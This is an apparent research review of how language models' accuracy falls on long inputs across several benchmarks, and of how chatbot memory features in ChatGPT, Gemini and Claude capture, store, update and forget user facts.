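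Wu and colleagues found that, across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversed preferences and retrieval tasks to blurred positions. That could explain why a model can copy a problem correctly and then fail to solve it, though the study compared whole tasks and did not trace individual errors. Adjusting the fast pairs in selected heads, again without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the best results from several settings tried on the same examples, so the gains are probably overstated.

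### Is masked text a fair stand-in for long text?

In the table, Llama did worse on GSM8K and HumanEval with masked filler than with visible spaces, which is odd if masking only removes a distraction. Liu's study of November 2026 suggests that this happens because masking leaves a long gap in positions, which never occurs in training.

Liu first repeated the masked MMLU test on two other open models and found similar losses of 11 to 18 points. The secret-code task then added a comparison missing from Du's experiment. Random numbers had not lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score when used as visible filler, but when Liu hid them, the score fell 46 points at 32,000 tokens.

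On MMLU, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text and 53.9% with that text masked. With visible blank spaces, it scored 36.0%. Blank spaces hurt this model's performance much more than neutral text did, so some of the losses in Du's experiment may come from the strangeness of the input. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length could still affect reasoning over longer inputs.

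### Shakespeare before a mathematics problem

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested newer models with ordinary text. They gave a model 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, followed by the whole problem in one piece, so the model had nothing to search for.

On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, all five reasoning models lost accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least, falling from 82.8% to 80.3%, and gpt-oss-120b lost the most, falling from 73.8% to 64.0%. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini lost no accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b fell by 20.7 points. These losses are mostly much smaller than those of the small models Du tested, but they can't come from failed search or from the distance between the evidence and the question.

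The models also reasoned more briefly. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 16,415 tokens of reasoning per mathematics problem instead of 28,771. In a closer study on easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner, and most of the shortening came afterwards, when it would normally check its work. Its reasoning mentioned the plays only to dismiss them as irrelevant.

To test whether the filler itself suppressed the checking, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. They don't know what inside the model causes this. An agent with a long history might likewise accept an answer that it would have checked in a fresh session, but the experiment did not involve agents.

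More checking recovered part of the loss. Gemma 4 31B had scored 72.7% without filler and 67.0% with the plays. When the team added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the finished reasoning, its score rose to 68.3% with the plays still in place and to 71.8% with them removed. Fine-tuning a smaller model on problems with irrelevant text brought its reasoning back to nearly full length, but the model still did worse with filler than without.

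### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also propose removing the long text as a remedy. The model first copies out the passages relevant to the question. It then receives a second request containing only those passages and the question, as if the user had opened a new chat.

With essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's GSM8K score at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points when there was no filler, so not all of the gain comes from a shorter input. The team tested the method with GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark. In these tasks, the model has to pick the right documents out of many. The largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. The copying step also discards misleading documents here, so the result doesn't show whether length or distraction had been the problem.

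The method works only if the model copies the right passages. On RULER, the open models often failed to do this, and they performed worse with the shortened prompt than with the full text. As with compaction, the second step cannot use anything the first step leaves out.

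## Advertised windows and usable length, 2025 to 2026

An advertised window of a million tokens tells readers how much text the model accepts. Chroma and Du's team showed that accuracy can fall on much shorter inputs, but neither gave a usable length to compare with the advertised one. Measuring usable length requires a task and a pass mark, and the result depends on which are chosen. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025, one choice gives a usable length of about 877,000 tokens and another gives about 8,000.

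### RULER and its pass mark

Comparisons of this kind go back to RULER, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at Nvidia published in April 2024. A program can generate its 13 tasks at any length. Eight are needle tests, most with extra needles or decoys. In another, the model must trace a chain of variables (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on), and in two more it must find the most frequent words in a text. The last two are the question-answering tasks that Du's team used.

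The team counted a length as effective if the model's average score there was above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. Every model had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens but passed only up to 64,000, and it scored 81.2% with its window full. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published results, lists only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba-1.5-large as scoring above 90% at 128,000 tokens.

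### Asking for the second poem

A passage is much harder for a model to find in a long input that also contains near-copies of it. *Michelangelo* (Vodrahalli, Ontanon and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced a test based on this idea, called multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). OpenAI later released its own version, which has become the usual benchmark.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for five pieces in turn: a poem about lighthouses, an essay about lighthouses, a poem about rain, another poem about lighthouses, and a riddle about lighthouses. The model must then reproduce the second poem about lighthouses, which is the fourth piece. The first piece is also a poem about lighthouses, so the model has to track the order too. Real test conversations run up to a million tokens and contain two, four or eight matching pieces. OpenAI's version scores an answer by its similarity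 to the right piece, so a wrong poem can get a little credit.

The number of needles changes what a score means. Imagine a model that always finds the matching pieces but knows their order in only a share p of cases, and otherwise picks one of the n pieces at random. Leaving partial credit aside, it scores

p + (1 − p)/n.

Guessing alone scores 50% with two needles and 12.5% with eight. To score 80%, a model that guesses whenever it can't identify the right needle must identify it 60% of the time with two needles and 77% of the time with eight.

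Vodrahalli and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models outperformed Gemini models on inputs of less than about 8,000 tokens. Their performance fell faster as inputs grew, however, so Gemini models could overtake them on very long inputs. A ranking of models at one input length may therefore not hold at another.

### Epoch AI's 80% length

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined two tests into a single measure of usable length for models released up to June 2025. The tests were the two-needle version of MRCR and Fiction.liveBench, the long-story test on which o3 did so well. For each model and test, Epoch fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which it crosses 80%. For example, a model that scores 90% at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 100,000 loses ten points each time the input grows tenfold, so its usable length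 on that test is 10,000 tokens.

Epoch then averaged the two lengths. If a model had results from only one test, Epoch estimated the other length from the relationship between the two across models. That relationship is loose, accounting for 37% of the variation.

| Model | Released | Advertised window | Usable length | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 | 0.005% |
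| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,500 | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 | 88% |

The model with the largest window has the shortest usable length. Of the models in this table, only o3 fits the rule of thumb, repeated in *Long Context Benchmarks*, that models can use 60% to 70% of their advertised window.

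Reasoning seems to affect usable length far more than window size does. Every model in Epoch's data with a usable length above 15,000 tokens could reason before answering. Some models have a second entry, whose label appears to mean an 8,000-token reasoning budget. With that setting, usable length rises from 2,500 to 10,600 tokens for Claude Opus 4 and from 18,400 to 142,000 for the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

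Epoch estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30 times a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. It reports that usable length grew much faster, by more than 250 times in nine months. Its fitted rate for usable length is about 3,000 times a year, but the interval runs from 200 to 20,000 because the data cover less than a year and only a few models had passed 100,000 tokens. The best usable length in Epoch's data rose from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, a factor of 128. Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the factor is 21, so usable length clearly grew quickly, but much of the reported growth depends on that one model.

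### What two tests can establish

Epoch's numbers are good enough to separate o3 from Llama 4 Scout, whose usable lengths differ by a factor of more than 250, but they are much less reliable for smaller differences. In the example above, if the model had scored 75% instead of 70% at 100,000 tokens, a change that could easily be noise, its usable length would have been about 21,500 tokens instead of 10,000.

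Epoch's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how unstable the measure is. Two versions with the date March 25 in their names have usable lengths of 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. The May version has 25,700 and the June version 877,000. It's hard to believe that the model itself got so much worse and then so much better within three months. The June figure is also an average of two lengths, so at least one of them must be 877,000 or more. If that one comes from Fiction.liveBench, it is an extrapolation, because that test stops at 192,000 tokens. Epoch calls such extrapolated lengths somewhat less reliable.

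A fixed pass mark also mixes up how good a model is at the task with how much length harms it. A model that scores 82% at 500 tokens and 78% at 50,000 has a usable length of 5,000, although it loses only four points over the whole range. Llama 4 Scout's 460 tokens therefore mean that its scores on these two tests drop below 80% very early, not that it is useless on anything longer. NoLiMa avoids this by measuring each model against its own score on short texts.

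The largest uncertainty is the choice of task, because the same model family can be badly affected by length on one test and barely affected on another. Epoch used the two-needle version of MRCR partly because it had the most data. On the eight-needle version, the June Gemini scores above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of its usable length on Epoch's measure. But *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000 on LongBench Pro, a set of tasks on long documents. Epoch thinks many real tasks are probably harder than its two tests, so its usable lengths are probably optimistic.

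### Eight needles, up to a million tokens

By the second half of 2025, the two-needle test was becoming too easy. GPT-5 scored 95.2% on it at 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now mainly use the eight-needle version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, gives the scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by input length, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, adds scores for two newer models on the longest inputs.

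| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 98.2% | 97.3% | – | – |
| 8,000–16,000 | 89.3% | 91.4% | – | – |
| 16,000–32,000 | 95.3% | 97.2% | – | – |
| 32,000–64,000 | 92.0% | 90.5% | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 85.6% | 86.0% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 77.0% | 79.3% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | – | 57.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1,000,000 | – | 36.6% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

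GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same wherever OpenAI tested both. Both score lower at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens than at 16,000 to 32,000, so a difference of a few points in this table means little.

GPT-5.2's column stops at 256,000 tokens, which *Long Context Benchmarks* takes to be the size of the model's window. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives a window of 400,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Reserving room for the longest answer leaves 272,000 tokens for input, so an advertised window can exceed even the amount of text a user can put in.

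OpenAI advertised a context window of a million tokens for GPT-5.4, but the standard window in Codex, its programming agent, was 272,000. The full million was an experimental option, and requests that exceeded the standard window used up a customer's usage limit twice as fast. ChatGPT's windows did not grow with that release.

Applying Epoch's 80% threshold to the eight-needle test gives a rough update of Epoch's curve. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 passed up to 128,000 and narrowly missed 80% in the next band. GPT-5.6 Sol passed up to 512,000, and GPT-6 Astra passed up to a million. The passing length grew about 125 times in 15 months. The measured increase could not have been much larger, because a million tokens is about the limit of Astra's window.

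Other companies made most of this progress before OpenAI. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5% at a million tokens, not far above guessing. Five months later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0%, about twice GPT-5.4's score in its longest band. Google had offered a million-token window since February 2024, two years before an Opus model had one, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 84.9% at 128,000 tokens to 26.3% at a million.

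Google has since released two versions of Gemini 4. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the later one as state of the art in "long horizon capabilities", but this refers to long tasks and does not necessarily mean a high score on long inputs. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers coding, office work and science but has no test of long inputs. The eight-needle scores for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are several releases old and should not be used to judge newer models.

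### Scores that do not compare

GPT-5.2 has three eight-needle scores at 256,000 tokens. The 77.0% in the table covers only inputs between 128,000 and 256,000. OpenAI also reported 70.0% for inputs grouped under 256,000, and Anthropic cites 63.9% in its documentation for a rival model. That last score comes from Context Arena, an outside site that tests models under its own settings. *Long Context Benchmarks* attributes the 13-point spread to differences in reasoning effort, averaging methods and other settings.

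Reasoning effort is a particular problem when comparing scores because developers choose the setting. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting, and for Astra it reported the best score at any setting. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, and *Long Context Benchmarks* compares the results with a Gemini 3 Pro score of 24.5% from Context Arena. Different test conditions may therefore explain part of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini, but at 50 points the gap is too large for them to explain all of it. Models may also perform much worse than their published scores when users run them at lower effort settings.

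Some comparisons mix up versions of the MRCR test. Google often quoted 91.5% at 128,000 tokens for a Gemini model, while its technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Pro between 54.3% and 58.0% on the eight-needle version at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* suggests that the higher number comes from a four-needle version or from the original MRCR. A score is of little use unless it is reported with the number of needles, the range of lengths and the reasoning effort.

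### Following links through a graph

In MRCR, the model has to find one passage, though it can be hard to identify. GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, requires the model to combine many small facts. The input is a long list of links between randomly named points. Suppose the list includes A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. In the "parents" task, the model might have to name every point that links to D, in this case B and C. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it might have to name the points exactly two steps from A, in this case only D. To find D, the model must first find B and C and then look up the links from each, so if it misses an early link, it can also miss all the points beyond that link.

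GPT-5.4 did well on both tasks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but much worse with inputs between 256,000 and a million tokens. Its score fell from 93.0% to 21.4% on BFS and from 89.8% to 32.4% on the parents task.

Newer models kept much more of their accuracy on long inputs. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview at 80.0%. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives BFS results for two later models as F1 scores, which penalize both omitted points and wrongly included ones. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths.

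Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task at a million tokens, 18 points above its BFS score at the same length. So by mid-2026, one of the best models could look up scattered facts in a full window almost without error, but still made a noticeable number of mistakes when each lookup depended on the previous one. The result should also apply to Claude Fable 5, which is more widely available and shares Mythos 5's capabilities.

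OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes scores for MRCR but not for GraphWalks. Willison took the near-perfect MRCR results as a sign that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge. That is fair for the task MRCR measures, but Astra has not solved every task on long inputs. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page that lists independent scores, gives the model 81% for long-context reasoning.

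### Questions about a pile of documents

Businesses more often want to ask questions about contracts or reports than to trace links between random names. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on answering questions about documents. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every answer was known in advance and no model could have seen the documents in training.

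Some questions could be answered from one document, and others required a count, sum or comparison across several. A third group tested whether the model would make up an answer when asked about people or things that did not exist, or details that a document did not contain. Roig ran each test eight times at each of four temperatures (a setting for how randomly the model chooses each token) and compared the models at their best temperature.

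Of the 35 models, 26 could take inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points from the shorter length to the longer one. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%, which Roig attributes to noise.

Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens and scored an average of 23.9 points lower than at 32,000. Three of them declined very differently from one another.

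| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.6 officially supports 200,000 tokens, but at that length it made up answers to 71.6% of the trap questions, compared with 7.0% at 32,000. Even with the settings that best limited this, all 11 models made up answers to more than 10% of the trap questions at 200,000 tokens. Scout still answered nearly half of all questions correctly at that length, which is more than 400 times the usable length Epoch gives it.

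Longer inputs contain more documents, so a question about all of them takes more steps. Some of the loss therefore comes from harder questions, a problem Du's team tried to avoid. Single-document questions better isolate the effect of length. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on those questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combine documents. Length, and the extra text that comes with it, did some harm by itself, but the model's ability to combine information declined much more, as with GraphWalks.

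Roig did not include the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the median of 10.4 points can't be applied to them. That median does describe what many organizations would get from a model they run on their own machines.

### A million tokens is a few hours of work

The best model of late 2026 can mostly tell near-identical passages apart in a very long input, which was a problem for models in 2025. Accuracy still drops when models have to combine many facts from a full window, and in many open models it drops a good deal well before the window is full. Window size has hardly changed. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, lists a million tokens for both *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)*, the same as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had in the first half of 2025. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year, they would have been more than 100 times larger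 by November 2026.

Epoch estimates ten tokens per line of code, so a million tokens holds about 100,000 lines, and many large programs don't fit. An agent can also fill that space with its own output. Artificial Analysis measures Fable 5.2's output at 103 tokens per second. If the model wrote without a break and kept everything, it would fill its window in about two hours and 40 minutes, not counting the documents and tool results it reads.

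Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of one million tokens, so earlier text must leave the window during such tasks.

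## ChatGPT's memory feature and its rivals

A model starts a new chat with nothing from the previous one, however large its context window. Chat companies work around this with product memory, in which software stores facts or past conversations and inserts some of them into later chats. On February 13, 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced a test with a small group of users. OpenAI launched the feature that April and opened it to free users in September.

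The first version of ChatGPT's memory kept a list of short facts about the user, called saved memories, such as owning a coffee shop or having a toddler who loves jellyfish. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, even if the user had never asked it to remember anything. Paying users got this first, and free users got a lighter version in June that drew on their recent conversations.

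OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the list was not enough because ChatGPT added to it only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and because the entries went out of date. Dreaming is OpenAI's name for a background process that goes through many old chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The April 2025 version did not work well enough alone, so it supplemented the list. The 2026 version, which *Dreaming* announced, can work without the list, though some users can still switch back to it.

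### How a remark reaches a later chat

Suppose a user mentions moving from Boston to Denver while asking about winter tyres, then weeks later asks for a restaurant nearby. For the remark to affect the answer, the software has to capture it, store it, select it from everything else in storage, and insert it into the prompt. OpenAI's announcements and its late-2026 help article *Memory in ChatGPT* describe only parts of this process.

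| Step | What OpenAI documents | What outsiders must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | ChatGPT saves facts during a chat, and dreaming collects more from old chats | How it judges which remarks matter |
| Storage | Saved memories are separate from chats, so deleting a chat leaves them in place; users also see a summary, which is incomplete | The form and size of the full record |
| Selection | ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply, not every time | How it measures relevance and how much it takes |
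| Insertion | A list of sources under a reply may show some of what ChatGPT used | That the selected text enters the model's context, and in what form |

We can safely infer that the text enters the context, because the model itself retains nothing between requests. Its exact wording is much less certain. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) says the closest thing he could find to an official announcement of the April 2025 change was a post on X.

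A model that saves memories can distort a fact as well as miss it. In one example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman was planning an academy, but the model recorded that she was already building it. In the same study, three open models failed 84 to 93 percentage points more often when answering from distorted memories than from correct ones, which is nearly as bad as having no memory of the fact.

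### Gemini and Claude in 2025

Google and Anthropic both started with recall on request. On February 13, 2025, Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that Google's subscribers could ask Gemini about earlier chats or have it build on earlier projects. Google made recall automatic that August. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn preferences from past conversations. It worked only with Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, and only in some countries. Google's *Catch up on the newest features in August’s Gemini Drop* (2025) lists the setting on August 15.

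Starting in August 2025, Claude could search past chats on request. Automatic memory followed on September 11 for business customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025), and in late October for individual subscribers.

The main difference was how much of the memory users could see. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* describes a single summary of everything Claude remembers, which the user can read and edit. Claude also kept a separate memory for each project, so details from one client's work would not turn up in another's. Willison, who had complained about ChatGPT's version, welcomed the visible summary and noted that OpenAI had added separate project memories a few weeks earlier.

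Anthropic changed the design of Claude's memory on August 25, 2026. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, one per topic, which Claude updates during a chat instead of afterwards. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same files.

### What LongMemEval found

OpenAI reports that dreaming improved ChatGPT's results on the company's own memory tests. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent test, part of which Chroma used in its study. The test has 500 questions, each with a made-up history of chats between a user and an assistant. The user often reveals facts indirectly. For example, someone who has bought a car might only ask for help with car insurance.

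Three of the seven question types draw on a single session and ask for a fact about the user, something the assistant said, or a reply that fits the user's preferences. The other four require the assistant to combine several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, reason about dates, or recognize that the history does not contain the answer. The standard histories come in two lengths, about 115,000 tokens and about 1.5 million tokens, and the longer one has 500 sessions.

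In August 2024, the team tested the memory of two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. Neither let outside programs use its memory feature, so annotators typed the chats into the websites. The test had 97 questions, each with a history of only three to six sessions. The annotators asked each question in a new chat.

| System | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
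| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |
| No memory feature, full history in the prompt | GPT-4o | 91.8% |

GPT-4o could answer nearly all the questions when given the conversations directly, so most of ChatGPT's errors came from its memory. ChatGPT generally recorded a fact soon after the user gave it, but often altered it later when compressing its notes. Coze more often failed to record the fact at all. ChatGPT did worse with GPT-4o than with the smaller model, but with 97 questions, some of that gap may be due to chance.

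Putting everything in the prompt works less well for longer histories. On the 115,000-token version, GPT-4o scored 60.6%, compared with 87.0% when it received only the relevant sessions. Wu and colleagues also found that storing whole exchanges gave better answers overall than storing only extracted facts, because extraction lost information. But adding the extracted facts to the search index helped the system find the right exchange and raised accuracy by 5.4%.

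Memory software has since pushed scores on the benchmark close to the maximum. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% with GPT-5.5 and at least 92.2% with each of seven other models. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running locally. These scores come from software built by researchers and developers, so they don't show how well the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps remember.

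Memory systems' scores depend heavily on the setup. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 58.0% with a small Qwen model and 65.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both with reasoning turned off. DeepSeek scored about the same, 66.6%, when given the full history instead. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that plain search of the stored chats scored 82% on a sample of 100 questions, or 90% with a second round of searching. Two systems with specially trained memory policies scored 78% and 79%, although they took more than 75 hours to build their memories, compared with about seven minutes for plain search.

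A high score also means less than it did in 2024. A million-token window can now hold the 115,000-token history eight times over, so a system can do well with very little selection.

### When the user moves to Denver

A memory that was correct when stored can become wrong later. If "lives in Boston" and "has moved to Denver" are both stored, a search for the user's home will probably find both, because both are relevant. Some facts go out of date even if the user says nothing new. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner recommendations on a trip to Singapore. After the trip, the old system still suggests takeaways there and treats the time as five in the morning. Dreaming is supposed to change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed.

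An outdated memory can mislead a model even when the prompt also contains the current one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on 74 questions about facts that had changed. With the current fact and some unrelated memories in the prompt, both models answered every question correctly. The study then replaced one unrelated memory with the outdated fact. Qwen2.5 answered 33 correctly and the newer Qwen3 answered 65, although the prompt made clear which statement was more recent.

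The effect may be smaller for personal facts. In one example, the "current" memory names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one names the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The model's training therefore supported the outdated memory, which it would not do for a fact such as where a particular user lives.

### An agent that did better without memory

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which nobody announces the change. An agent works through 160 tasks, choosing a tool for each and remembering which tools succeeded. In a later phase, called full reversal, the tool that used to work stops working, and the agent can learn this only from its failures. The agent is a simple program, not a language model, so that differences in the results come only from the memory rules. The team ran the test 50 times with different random seeds.

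It also ran one version that opened real data files and another that reversed a user's preferences. The last column of the table comes from an existing benchmark in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers questions about plainly stated facts, some of which change.

| Memory rule | Tools reversed | Same, with real files | Preferences reversed | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (append-only) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.583 |
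| Newest entry replaces the old one | 0.210 | 0.203 | – | 0.890 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.837 | – |
| Withdraw contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.872 | 0.890 |

Zhou and colleagues use a calculation to explain how an agent can do worse with memory than without it. Suppose an outdated entry gets into the prompt with probability ξ, and the agent follows it with probability η. The entry then causes an error with probability ξη. If ξ is 0.8 and η is 0.7, the entry causes errors in 56% of tasks. Memory does more harm than good whenever ξη is larger than the benefit from the entries that are still correct.

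TEPA fixes this by giving every memory a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, such as "home city" and "Boston". It counts the observations that support the value (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the value is still valid as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA withdraws an entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with three supporting observations starts at 0.8 and would need nine contradictions to fall that far. A second, faster rule withdraws an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, if there are at least three outcomes. Withdrawn entries go to an archive, where they no longer affect answers but people can inspect them. TEPA can restore them if they become true again. Without withdrawal, the score fell back to 0.211.

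Replacing old entries with new ones didn't help in the tool tests because the software saved only successes. The outdated entry stayed, and kept leading the agent to the wrong tool, until another tool worked. When the new fact was stated outright, as with the move to Denver, simple replacement did as well as TEPA, so an assistant that knows which entry to replace doesn't need a more elaborate method.

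On the full preference test, an extended version of TEPA removed the harm from outdated preferences, but its score of 0.910 was not statistically better than that of an agent with no memory. TEPA also scored only 0.040 on questions that require linking several facts.

When a user moves to a new city, the stored memories of their gym, commute and time zone may all be out of date, and none of them has the key "home city". *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tested how well a language model could revise all the memories that a change affects. The model's F1 score was 64.2 for memories one step from the change but 25.7 for those three or more steps away.

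Old information can be worth archiving. The user may still need the Boston address for a tax form, for example. *PreCoMem* (2026) separates updates, where the old memory used to be true, from corrections, where it was wrong from the start. Agents may also need a record of their failures. In *AMBER* (2026), web agents with append-only memory repeated a rejected action 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for agents that overwrote their notes. Overwriting often erased the error message, which led to the extra repeats.

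### Most research is about storing and finding memories

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that they concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or discarding it. It describes rollback, the undoing of a bad entry and whatever followed from it, as the rarest capability. The survey does not claim to be exhaustive, and the amount of research on a problem is weak evidence of how well any product handles it.

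Removing a memory from ChatGPT is harder than adding one. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but leaves the source in place.

Telling an assistant that a saved memory is wrong may not be enough either. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved questionable claims from a user. When the user took the claims back in conversation, one agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Editing the stored notes lowered it to 30.3%.

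### Preferences and projects

Product memory suits facts that are short, stable and useful in many chats, such as a user's diet or job. It can also store some facts about a project. Anthropic's examples include a deadline moved to September and a conference's headcount, city and speakers. Users can find and correct such details in Claude's topic files.

A project that lasts several weeks also depends on exact figures, failed attempts and the reasons for past decisions. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail from every conversation, and *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to save anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had to leave out questions about the assistant's own statements because neither ChatGPT nor Coze remembered what it had said. Many of a project's results are in those statements. ChatGPT can now refer to past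 chats, which should help, but users can't be sure it will find the right passage.

Regular rewriting tends to preserve the main facts better than the details. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrote its text memory every night. The agent could answer 59% to 89% of questions about the previous ten nights, with no downward trend, but its memory's size limit removed an average of 52 details over that time. The agent was experimental, but OpenAI's dreaming also condenses old chats in the background and could lose details in the same way.

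Memory systems can also record suggestions as decisions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as established facts. After a revision, Hermes kept the old value in 27% to 47% of cases. Such errors could do more harm in a project than in a restaurant recommendation, because the agent could spend days working on a plan that nobody approved.

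Keeping the whole project in a single chat avoids relying on product memory, but the chat app may not send the model the whole conversation. On June 4, 2026, *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reported complaints from subscribers whose plans advertised a million-token window. One user said the app could take in a huge file at first but forgot earlier instructions and code after about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Some Reddit users said AI Studio, Google's site for developers, provided the full window, which would suggest the problem is in the app, not the model. These are a few users' impressions, and Google had not yet answered Simons's questions.

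Memory built for a particular project can work much better. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that keeps rules, stored findings and handover notes for its research projects. On one task, two runs without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with memory passed all 10. The test favours memory because the correct answers came from the agent's own store, but it shows that stored details can change what an agent does. Errors in the store also carried over into the agent's work, and correcting them in the store fixed its later behaviour without changing the model.

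## Playing Pokémon for weeks with written notes

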